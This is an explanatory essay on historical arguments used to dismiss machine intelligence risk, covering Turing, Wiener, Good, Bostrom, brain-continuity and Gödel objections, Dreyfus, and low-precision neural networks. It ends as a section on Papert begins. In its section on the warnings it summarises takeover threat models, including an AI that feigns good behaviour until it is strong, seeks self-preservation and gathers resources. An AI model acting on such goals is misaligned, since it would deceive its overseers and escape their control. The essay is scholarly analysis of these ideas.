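# Recurring arguments used to dismiss machine intelligence risk, 1950 to 2015

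## What was warned of, and how a dismissal works

Machine intelligence, or artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability of a machine to do tasks that need intelligence when people do them. Warnings about where it might lead are older than the electronic computer. In an 1863 essay, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to us. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) follows the idea from that essay into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Once electronic computers existed, mathematicians made similar but more technical forecasts. Between 1950 and 2015, engineers, writers and philosophers answered with a small set of recurring arguments: machines are discrete, they only shuffle symbols, they only follow instructions, they have no will, they are too far off, and we can switch them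 off.

An argument is a dismissal if it concludes that the danger needs no attention, but not if it concludes that the danger is real but smaller than claimed. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, make much the same distinction between "denialism", which rejects the danger outright, and "skepticism", which accepts some danger but doubts its extent.

### Computers, programs and learning

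Most of the arguments start from a fact about what a computer is. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared the digital computer to a clerk who works from a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them. The machine has a store, which serves as the clerk's paper and holds numbers in numbered positions. An executive unit carries out single operations, such as an addition. A control takes the instructions in order and makes sure that each one is carried out.

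The book of rules is also kept in the store as numbers, and this table of instructions is the program. One instruction might mean "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302". Another might be a conditional jump, which goes to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 holds a zero and otherwise continues to the next instruction. Conditional jumps let a short program repeat itself until some condition holds, so a few lines can produce a very long computation.

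A digital computer is a discrete-state machine, which moves by definite steps between separate states. A light switch has two states, and Turing calculated that the Manchester computer of his day had about 2 to the power of 165,000. He also stressed that digital computers are universal. With enough storage and speed, and the right program, a digital computer can imitate any other discrete-state machine, so what it can do depends mostly on its program.

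A person need not write down everything that a program ends up doing. Take a program that plays checkers by giving each possible move a score,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …,

where the x's measure such things as pieces gained and freedom to move, and the w's are weights that fix how much each one counts. In the simplest version the programmer chooses the weights and they stay put. In a learning version the machine goes back over the record of past games, works out which weights go best with winning, and plays on with those. The programmer wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights, but the values come from the games. That makes it a learning machine, one whose behaviour depends partly on experience or data, and winning is its objective, the quantity that its builders set it to achieve. The language models of the 2020s, neural networks that learn to predict text, work on the same general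 principle, with vastly more weights and with text in place of checkers games.

### The warnings, 1951 to 2014

Turing gave two radio talks on machine intelligence in 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he asked where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. Even if people kept control of the machines, perhaps by cutting the power at the right moments, he expected humanity to feel humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

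Turing went further in the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines are possible, and said they would probably soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as they do in *Erewhon*.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised a more practical worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory whose program aims at maximum productivity. The factory may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine need not be cleverer than a person to cause this kind of harm. If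 it works faster than its operators can follow, it may do the damage before they know there is anything to stop. So we had better be sure, Wiener wrote, that the purpose we put into the machine is the one "which we really desire".

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, supplied the best-known mechanism for a sudden change. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In the passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good concluded that after the first such machine people would never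 have to invent anything again, so long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. (Good was no simple pessimist. The paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building the thing early.)

The explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too fast. If one generation improves on the last by 10 percent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Good's argument establishes that a feedback loop would exist, but how strong it would be is an empirical question.

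Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, assembled these pieces into a book-length case in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. Bostrom argued that machines might pass from roughly human ability to superintelligence quickly, and that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, including goals that people would find worthless. Nearly every goal also gives its holder a reason to stay in operation and gather resources, which are called instrumental goals because they help achieve other goals. A superintelligence with a badly chosen objective could then push humanity aside without hating it, and might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Bostrom concluded that people must solve the problem of control before such a machine exists. Many of these ideas were old by then. In *AI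 Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such ideas, lukeprog (2012) finds self-preservation, resource-gathering and feigned defeat in a single 1977 novel about a computer worm.

### Was Turing joking?

Commentators disagree about how to take the 1951 remark. Lukeprog's timeline lists it as a straightforward argument for rapid takeover. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called this side of the talks "comic-strip stuff". In *Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot (2015) found "gentle mockery" of people who feared the machines, though she said the humour had a "serious edge". The Oxford University Press blog article *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* describes Turing as satirising both optimists and pessimists, and treats his mention of *Erewhon* as the sign of irony.

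That last piece of evidence is weak because the article conflates the two talks. It reads Turing's remarks about cutting the power and about being overtaken by the pig or the rat in light of his *Erewhon* reference, but he made those remarks in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which doesn't mention Butler's book. It also shortens "remote but not astronomically remote" to "remote", dropping the part that expresses concern. Turing's contemporaries did not see Butler only as a comedian, either. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) records that the mathematician Claude Shannon reread *Erewhon* in 1953 and found its chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic".

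Gonçalves (2023) argues in *Irony with a Point* that Turing sincerely believed the machines were possible, and that he was satirizing intellectuals who feared for their position. This reading fits the texts better. The steps of Turing's argument are the same whether or not he was joking, so a reader learns nothing about the danger by settling that question.

### Three claims in one warning

A full warning, such as Bostrom's, contains three claims. The *capability claim* is that machines could match or surpass people at most intellectual work. The *harm claim* is that such machines could act against human interests without anyone intending it. The *urgency claim* is that work on the danger is needed now. In 1951, Turing asserted something like the first two but proposed no work.

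The full warning depends on all three, so a critic has to refute only one. The Oxford University Press article disputes the urgency. It argues that nobody calls today's space travel a catastrophic risk on the grounds that future astronauts might bring back incurable diseases, and that the time to plan for a machine dystopia is just as far off, "if it ever comes at all".

To dismiss the warning, a critic has to show that at least one of three probabilities is close to zero. Let c be the probability of the capability claim, h the probability of the harm claim if the capability claim is true, and u the probability of the urgency claim if both are. The probability of the whole warning is c × h × u. Someone who sets each factor at one half gets one in eight, which is far too high to ignore when the stake is control of the future. Good made the same point in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces.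 He argued that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine is small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it is not too early to consider the possibility.

Refuting the capability claim would defeat Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and most of Bostrom's case, but not a warning about fast machines with the wrong objective. Wiener's bottle factory is a small example of that danger. J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths in London, holds that computers will never reproduce all human cognitive faculties but may threaten humanity's existence anyway.

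### The shape of a dismissal

Nearly every dismissal starts from a premise about machines, usually something they lack, and ends with "no danger". Between the two there has to be a linking premise, the step that carries the argument from the fact about machines to the conclusion that they are safe. Dismissers often leave it unstated. Take the short argument "machines cannot feel, so they cannot harm us". Written out, it is:

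1. Machines cannot feel.
2. Only something that feels can harm us.
3. Therefore machines cannot harm us.

The dismissal depends on line 2, which is false. Floods harm people, and so would Wiener's factory, though it has no desires or resentments. Most people who hear the short version argue instead about line 1, which raises a deep question about consciousness.

A defender can weaken line 2 to "only something that feels can *wish* us harm", which may well be true. But the conclusion then becomes "machines cannot wish us harm", and the claim that machines could harm us never depended on their wishing to. The argument therefore fails even if its premise about feeling is correct, so critics don't need to make the harder case that machines have feelings.

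### Turing's nine objections

Many of the premises come from an older debate about whether machines can think. In 1950 Turing proposed to replace that question with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then listed nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine:

1. Theological: thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and God has given no soul to machines.
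2. "Heads in the sand": thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible.
3. Mathematical: theorems such as Gödel's limit what any discrete-state machine can answer, and the human mind escapes those limits.
4. Consciousness: a machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything does not equal a brain.
5. Various disabilities: no machine will ever do X, where X may be having a sense of humour, falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream.
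6. Lady Lovelace's: a computer originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to do.
7. Continuity in the nervous system: the brain is not a discrete-state machine, so no such machine can mimic it.
8. Informality of behaviour: no set of rules covers all that a person does, so people are not machines.
9. Extrasensory perception: people may have telepathic powers that a machine lacks.

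None of these is an argument that machines are safe. The "heads in the sand" objection even takes the danger for granted, and offers it as a reason to disbelieve in the machines. Yet critics of the warnings later put several of them to that use. Wiener caught the Lovelace objection in the act of changing jobs. People told him that nothing comes out of a machine which nobody has put into it. They inferred that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, and on that basis, he reported, many "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques". (Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a rebuttal of Wiener the same year.)

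How much force an objection keeps after the change depends on what the critic denies. Critics who raise the mathematical objection or the objection from disabilities deny that machines can do certain things. If they are right, and if those things matter, their objections count directly against the capability claim. A critic who raises the objection from consciousness can grant that the machine writes the sonnet and deny only that it has an inner life. The capability claim is about work, so a machine that does the work without an inner life satisfies it completely. To conclude that such a machine is safe, the critic must add that only a conscious machine could be dangerous, as the philosopher John Searle did in his 2014 review of Bostrom's book.

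### How to judge one

Three questions can be put to any of these arguments. Was the premise true? Did the conclusion follow? What has happened since? The answers can come apart, and Good's own forecast gives an example. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. A critic who replied in 1965 that no such machine would arrive by 2000 would have been right, and Good wrong. If the critic had gone on to say that nobody need think about safeguards before then, the conclusion would not have followed, because nobody knew how long the safeguards would take to devise. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy press this point against critics who call the danger too distant. (Their survey sorts sceptical arguments by the type of mistake involved, which leaves little room for finding that a sceptic had a point.)

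Refuting every dismissal made between 1950 and 2015 would not show that the danger is real, just as a bad argument that a bridge is safe is not evidence that the bridge will fall. The claims about capability, harm and urgency would still need their own arguments.

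## Discrete machines and continuous brains

One family of critics holds that a digital computer is simply the wrong kind of thing to rival a brain. Written out in full as a dismissal, the argument goes:

1. Brains work with quantities that vary continuously.
2. Digital computers jump between separate states.
3. Therefore digital computers cannot do what brains do.
4. Therefore we have nothing to fear from them.

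The argument is missing two premises. Line 3 follows only if no machine with separate states can match a continuous one closely enough to do its work. Line 4 follows from line 3 only if a machine must do what brains do to endanger us. People have argued about lines 1 and 3 since the 1940s, but few went on to line 4.

A digital machine does not literally jump between states, because its voltages pass through all the values in between. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing a book on the limits of computers for The New York Review of Books in 1973, compared an adding machine with a slide rule. His point was that every position of the slide rule stands for some number, while the positions between the adding machine's clicks stand for nothing. He wrote that the point was not that "one clicks and the other creeps".

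### Is the brain continuous?

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated nerve cells as logic gates, mainly because a nerve cell either fires or does not. Logic gates are components that take a few binary digits and output one. On their account, the brain worked much like a digital computer.

*Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (Piccinini, 2022) describes a March 1950 conference at which the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard argued that the brain was more analog than digital. In the discussion that followed, participants used those two words in at least three senses. A train of nerve pulses can be digital in one sense, because each pulse is all-or-none, and analog in another, because the pulse rate, which carries much of the information, varies continuously. Piccinini thinks the brain is neither a digital nor an analog computer but a third kind of thing.

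Turing changed his mind about whether the brain is a discrete machine. In 1947 he implied that brains are digital computing machines, in 1948 he thought they were probably continuous, and in 1950 he wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". Throughout this period he expected that digital computers would think, so he evidently thought little depended on the answer.

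In lectures published in 1958, after his death, John von Neumann, who wrote the first paper on the design of electronic general-purpose computers, judged the nervous system to be mainly digital with some analog processes. For example, pulses can release a chemical whose build-up sets off more pulses. He was more struck by the system's imprecision. Nerve fibres signal the strength of a stimulus by the frequency of their pulses, usually between 50 and 200 a second. He estimated that this gives two or three decimal digits of precision, whereas an artificial computer would need ten or twelve for work of that complexity. He was asking how brains compute, and drew no conclusion about whether machines could be dangerous.

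The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the same evidence against AI research in his 1972 attack on the field. His main argument concerned rules and skill, but he also listed four assumptions behind the field's optimism. One was the "biological assumption" that the brain processes information in discrete operations, using some equivalent of on/off switches. Dreyfus replied that the all-or-none pulses of neurons don't prove this. He argued that the brain would be digital only if each pulse stood for a step in the processing, and that it would be analog if the smallest meaningful unit were the rate of the pulses.

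Dreyfus was right that the brain's pulses do not settle whether it is digital. The article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who said that few people still believed in digital brains by the early 1970s and that "nobody argued against Dreyfus" on the point. Dreyfus went further and argued that the biological evidence, if relevant at all, counted against achieving intelligence with digital computers. This claim is line 3 of the argument, and it depends on an unstated premise.

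### Turing's reply

Turing had already granted line 1 and attacked the step to line 3. As he fairly stated it, the objection is that a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse, so a machine that rounds off every value can't be expected to imitate the brain.

He answered with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solved equations by means of turning disks and represented a number by the angle through which a disk had turned. Suppose someone asks it for the value of π, about 3.1416. Its answer will be a little off, and a digital computer has no way to predict exactly how far off. But the computer can give the right sort of answer by choosing at random from a short list:

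| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406 and typically vary by about 0.009 either way. An interrogator who sees only typed answers would find it very difficult to tell which machine had produced them. If the interrogator collected thousands of answers and noticed that the real analyser gave 3.13 slightly more often, the programmer could adjust the probabilities or use finer steps.

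The reply works because imitating a kind of system is much easier than predicting what a particular one will do next. A weather simulation can produce a believable year of weather for Leeds, even though it can't predict whether it will rain there on a given afternoon next year. Likewise, to replace a bookkeeper, a machine must keep books as well as bookkeepers do, but it doesn't have to reproduce a particular bookkeeper's thoughts.

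The sensitivity of nerve cells also counts against the objection. Brains have many small disturbances of their own, so if errors that small were enough to destroy intelligence, brains would not be intelligent either.

### What noise does to a continuous signal

Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first stored-program computers at Cambridge, revived the argument in *Communications of the ACM* in August 1992. Gordon Novak, an AI researcher at the University of Texas, replied in the December issue with *Letter in response to M. V. Wilkes* (Novak, 1992). He summarised the argument as the claim that digital computers cannot simulate the analog brain, and called it "old, tired, and very wrong". Both men were arguing about whether artificial intelligence is possible, and Novak did not mention danger in his letter.

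Novak mainly objected that Wilkes credited the brain with unlimited analog accuracy. Real nerve cells have to keep working as body temperature and the nutrients in the blood change, and we lose some of them as we age. People remain intelligent even when they are tired, hungry, or have had a few drinks. Novak estimated that the brain's components are stable to two digits at best, while even lower-precision computer arithmetic carries six.

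The comparison is easy to work through. Suppose that a signal can take any value between 0 and 1, but noise blurs it so that a receiver can read it only to within 1 percent of the range. The receiver can then tell about 100 levels apart, and the number of bits needed to label 100 levels is

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6.

A 7-bit number has 128 levels, spaced 0.78 percent of the range apart. Rounding the signal to the nearest level shifts it by at most 0.39 percent, which is less than the noise already does, so the receiver loses no usable information. Novak's six digits give a million levels, or about 20 bits, with steps 10,000 times smaller than the noise.

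One objection, which von Neumann stressed, is that rounding errors can accumulate over a long calculation. But noise enters a brain at every step too, and a programmer can halve the rounding error by adding one more bit. Another objection is that brains pool many cells. Averaging 10,000 cells with independent noise makes the result 100 times more precise, so cells that each represent a value to within 1 percent can together represent it to within 0.01 percent. This raises the number of bits a computer needs to match the brain from 6.6 to 13.3, so about seven more bits give the computer the same gain in precision that the brain gets from using 10,000 times as many cells.

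The fine detail may lie in the timing of the pulses. In *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, Eliasmith (2000) divided time into short bins and calculated how much information a pulse could carry by falling in one bin rather than another. For a cell that fires ten times a second, the maximum is between five and six bits per pulse with bins of 5 milliseconds, and 14.7 bits with bins of 10 microseconds. The maximum rises without limit as the bins shrink towards zero, so if exact timing mattered, every pulse would carry infinite information and no digital machine could match the brain.

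Noise limits how much information the timing of a nerve pulse can carry. Nerve fibres add a few microseconds of jitter over 10 centimetres, and the junctions between cells release their chemical messengers erratically. In experiments that Eliasmith cites, the neural code was most efficient with time bins of 0.4 milliseconds and less efficient with smaller ones. At the 0.4-millisecond resolution, a pulse carries about three bits.

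Eliasmith concludes that the brain is discrete, in steps of about a millisecond. The evidence doesn't fully support this, since a blurred signal is not the same as a digital one, and his conclusion depends on the assumption that everything relevant to thinking passes through the pulses. Hormones also affect thinking, though they are noisy too. Answering Wilkes requires only the weaker result that a finite and rather small number of bits can carry whatever the brain's signals carry.

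### Infinitely precise values

The remaining objection is that a continuous quantity has, in theory, infinitely many decimal places, while a computer stores only some of them. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1995 that digital machines' inability to use every real number was potentially a severe limitation. His argument would be plausible if a brain could store exact values and act on them, because the digits of a single real number could encode the answers to an infinite list of questions, even a list of answers that no program could compute and no finite number of bits could store.

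The voltage of a nerve cell has only a limited number of meaningful digits. It changes by about 70 millivolts across the cell's membrane when the cell fires. In a cell with a capacitance of 100 picofarads, which is fairly ordinary, that change amounts to about 44 million elementary charges, so an eighth decimal digit of the voltage would describe a fraction of one ion. Heat and chemistry randomize the digits long before the eighth, and no other part of the brain can recover a digit once noise has swamped it.

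Dreyfus made a more practical version of the argument. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain by solving the equations of its physics and chemistry, but doubted that any computer could ever finish the calculation. He cited the biophysicist Hans Bremermann, who calculated that no computing device can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. Even a computer the size of the Earth would soon have too many possibilities to check if they multiplied at every step of a problem.

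Bremermann's limit is real, but simulating a brain would not come close to it. Even on the generous assumption that a brain has 10¹⁵ connections and that a simulation must update each of them a thousand times a second, handling a hundred bits each time, the total is 10²⁰ bits per second. That is 27 orders of magnitude below the limit for a single gram of matter. Only an atom-by-atom simulation would need vastly more, and the noise argument gives a reason to think that most of that detail is irrelevant.

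The continuity argument still has some force as a point about efficiency. A soap bubble settles into its shape at once, while a digital computer may take a long time to simulate the same forces. Eliasmith reports that analog chips in the 1990s packed 10 to 100 times as much computation into a given area as digital ones, and used much less power. Analog methods may well explain some of the brain's efficiency. But a machine can still do the same job using a thousand times as much electricity.

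### Networks that run on four bits

Von Neumann insisted that no known computing machine could work reliably at the low precision of the brain. Engineers have since built machines that do much of their work at even lower precision. A language model's weights are numbers, and using fewer bits for each one saves memory and electricity. Eight-bit formats have become popular for training these models, according to *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026), and four-bit formats are the next step.

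Four bits allow only 16 codes. *Four Over Six* (2025) lists the values they represent in NVFP4, a format from the chipmaker Nvidia: plus or minus 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Small blocks of numbers share a scale factor, which stretches these values to fit the block. The spacing is still very coarse. There is no value between 4 and 6, so rounding a number that falls at 5 changes it by a sixth of the largest value in its block.

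Even so, the networks learn. Nvidia's researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using four-bit arithmetic for most of the work, and compared it with the same model trained at eight bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives these scores, in percent, on three broad tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Test | 8-bit | 4-bit |
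|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Global MMLU | 74.00 | 74.94 |

The four-bit model scored 0.8 points lower on one test, about the same on another and 0.9 points higher on the third. However, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compared training recipes on models with 8 and 30 billion weights, found that a large model recovers its accuracy only if some layers stay at higher precision.

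Engineers also use stochastic rounding, a trick Turing would have recognised, in which 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7. The results average out to 2.3. Since each output of a network depends on sums over many numbers, much of the rounding error cancels.

Systems whose components have 16 settings now manage a good deal of fluent language and flexible problem-solving. Critics who maintain that either ability requires finely graded components have to explain these systems, though none of this shows how brains work.

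### From thinking to danger

Of the people in this dispute, Dreyfus came closest to using the argument to dismiss the risk. Williams described Dreyfus's book as an attempt to allay the fear that digital machines would equal or surpass human ability, by showing on philosophical grounds that they could not. If the argument had succeeded, it would have been a good reason to worry less.

Even on Dreyfus's own terms, the argument was not fully reassuring, because he allowed that people might one day build artificial organisms out of analog parts. Williams pointed out that anyone who understood such an organism well enough to build it would understand how its structure produced its behaviour, and it is then unclear why a digital machine could not model that structure. Even if it couldn't, an analog machine that outwitted us would be no less of a problem than a digital one, so line 4 could at most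 help us decide which kind of hardware to watch.

In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, the historian of technology George Dyson agreed with the critics that no single deterministic digital machine will ever think as we do. But he advised readers to worry less about digital computers controlling their lives and more about analog ones. In another Edge essay, *The Third Law*, he argued that the danger lies in control rather than intelligence, and that analog systems already govern the flow of goods, traffic and ideas.

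Dyson's advice is less reassuring about digital computers than it sounds, because he defines "analog" broadly. His analog machines may run as "higher-level processes on a substrate of digital components". He counts them as analog because they treat streams of bits as continuous functions, and because their meaning lies in the pattern of connections rather than in the underlying code. A language model running on an ordinary digital chip arguably fits that description. Dyson therefore accepted much of the argument about brains and computers but still feared some machines.

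The argument's last premise, that a machine must do what a brain does to be dangerous, would be false even if every machine were digital in the narrowest sense. Wiener's hypothetical bottle factory bankrupts its owner without doing anything like what a brain does.

### Consciousness and living matter

The contrast between brains and computers is more influential in the debate about consciousness. Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that animals perform functions no computer can compute, and that digital machines will therefore never be conscious. His case relies mostly on the mathematical objection and less on analog precision. In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends what he calls a form of biological naturalism. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation alone may not be enough to produce it. Seth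 thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

The noise calculation shows that a digital machine can reproduce the information the brain's signals carry. This does not refute Seth, because he doubts that reproducing the signals is enough for consciousness. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and perhaps a simulated brain would feel nothing. People who think that consciousness consists in the right computation disagree, and neither side has an experiment that would settle the question.

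Intelligence differs from wetness in this respect because much of its output is information, and a simulated calculation gives a real answer. If a program that simulates a stockbroker sends a sell order to the exchange, the exchange sells the shares. Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, so his view does not contradict the claim about what machines can do. It does bear on whether a machine could suffer, and therefore on what we might owe it.

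## Tasks said to lie beyond any program

Other critics picked something that people do and argued that no program could ever do it. Turing listed many such claims in 1950 under "various disabilities", and suspected that most of them came from experience with the clumsy, single-purpose machines people had seen so far. Two versions had serious arguments behind them, one from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose based on a theorem of logic, and one from Hubert Dreyfus based on the troubles of early AI research.

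### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a mechanical procedure can check whether a string of symbols is a valid proof. Let S be any formal system that is strong enough for simple arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G, that is true but that S cannot prove.

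Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so that facts about proofs became facts about numbers. He then built a sentence G that is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G in S. If S proved G, some number would be the code of that proof, and S could prove this too, because it includes basic arithmetic. S would then have proved both G and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

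The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Every machine is a concrete version of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. So for any such machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
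5. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas (2003) recalled in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that he was replying to Turing, who had already considered the objection. Turing granted that any particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of them. People often give wrong answers, so he saw little reason for them to feel superior when a machine gives one. He added that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Someone may outdo one machine by supplying its Gödel sentence, but a second machine could have that sentence as an axiom. Lucas answered that the second machine also has a Gödel sentence, whose truth the mind can see too.

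### The premise about consistency

Lucas's answer depends on step 3, which is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent. A machine working in S can prove that conditional too, because the reasoning uses nothing beyond what S contains. To assert G itself, a person has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency, but that doesn't mean people can establish it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

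We may feel sure that a small, familiar system is free of contradictions. But nobody could tell by looking at a system complicated enough to match everything a mathematician does, with perhaps billions of lines of rules. Good logicians have been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system to serve as the foundation of arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

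In practice, people come to trust such systems partly by testing them. Lean is a language for writing proofs, which a small program called the kernel checks. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers responded with more independently written checkers, and with checkers whose correctness they could prove mathematically. A bug in a kernel is a fault in the program, not in the logic behind it, but Lucas's machine is also a program, and his argument requires us to see that it has no such faults.

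Lucas anticipated part of this. He accepted that people contradict themselves, but treated their contradictions as slips, which they correct when someone points them out. That is a fair description of people, but it would also describe a program that guesses, checks its guesses and withdraws the bad ones. The hardware of such a program follows exact rules, but its answers can contain errors, and Gödel's theorem does not stop it from asserting its own Gödel sentence. In a 1947 lecture Turing said that if we expect a machine to be infallible, "it cannot also be intelligent".

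One early reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compared Lucas's argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Critics showed how the trick works by applying it to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Other people can see that it is true and assert it without contradiction, but nobody concludes from this that their minds are of a different kind from his.

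### Penrose's version

Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave it a more careful form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He used computations that run forever in place of unprovable sentences. Some programs stop and others never do, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that a given program never will. Suppose that a single procedure A captures all the methods they have for doing this. A examines a program and its input, and stops only if it has established that the program will run forever on that input. The argument then goes:

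1. Number all the programs that take one number as input.
2. Let A examine program n running on input n. This is itself a computation that depends only on n, so it is somewhere on the list, say as program k.
3. Now let A examine program k running on input k. By the choice of k, this examination and the thing it examines are the same computation.
4. If the computation stops, A has established that it never stops, so A has made a mistake.
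5. If A never makes mistakes, the computation runs forever. We have just shown this, but A can never report it.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound procedure, meaning one they could know to be free of error. The brain could still run a sound procedure too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound, or a slightly unsound one. Penrose thought both unlikely because mathematicians agree so firmly about proofs. But we would also expect such agreement among people who have similar brains and training and check each other's work.

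In 1994 Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are not machines. Suppose a person knows that she is a certain machine and that her mathematical reasoning is sound. Then she knows that the machine is sound, so she can assert its Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot do. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers replied that the second assumption is at fault, because a reasoner who claims to know that all its own reasoning is sound runs into contradiction whether or not it is a machine.

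Penrose then proposed that brains exploit some physical process that no computer can simulate, perhaps an undiscovered one involving quantum gravity. If such a process exists, the brain is not a machine in Lucas's sense, but the Gödel argument gives little reason to expect that it does.

### Dreyfus and the stalled projects

Dreyfus began from evidence instead of logic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared forecasts like these with results and repeatedly found quick early success followed by stagnation.

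The chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary for translation, now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". In 1960 the creator of a geometry program had written that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but none did in that time. Dreyfus also checked a claim that the same program had found a proof missed by the greatest mathematicians for 2,000 years. It proved an elementary theorem about isosceles triangles, and an earlier commentator had traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300.

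Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He thought programs succeeded at tasks where a machine could list the possibilities and check them, and failed at tasks that people do in some other way. A chess player, for example, notices that a rook is undefended without examining every piece, and only then starts to work out moves.

Dreyfus's clearest example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just fought with the owner. A program that examines every possibly relevant fact will never finish, and one that checks only a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. People, Dreyfus said, keep such facts on the fringes of consciousness until they matter. Language raises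 a similar problem, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which is made of other words. A computer therefore seems to face a circular task in which "every word must be made determinate before any word can be made determinate".

He sorted intelligent activities into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Yes |
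| Non-formal | Riddles, real translation, recognising varied and distorted patterns | No |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Yes |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder theorem-proving | Only to a small extent |

Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) put more weight on the nature of skill, and argued mainly against the assumption that skilled people follow rules which someone could in principle write down. The rule "slow down when the road is wet", for example, has exceptions, such as when an ambulance is close behind, and a longer rule that includes the ambulance will have exceptions of its own. Either the rules go on without end or at some point the driver sees what to do without following a rule. Following the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that people owe this sense of what matters to their bodies, needs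 and upbringing among other people, none of which a digital computer has.

### Papert's rebuttal

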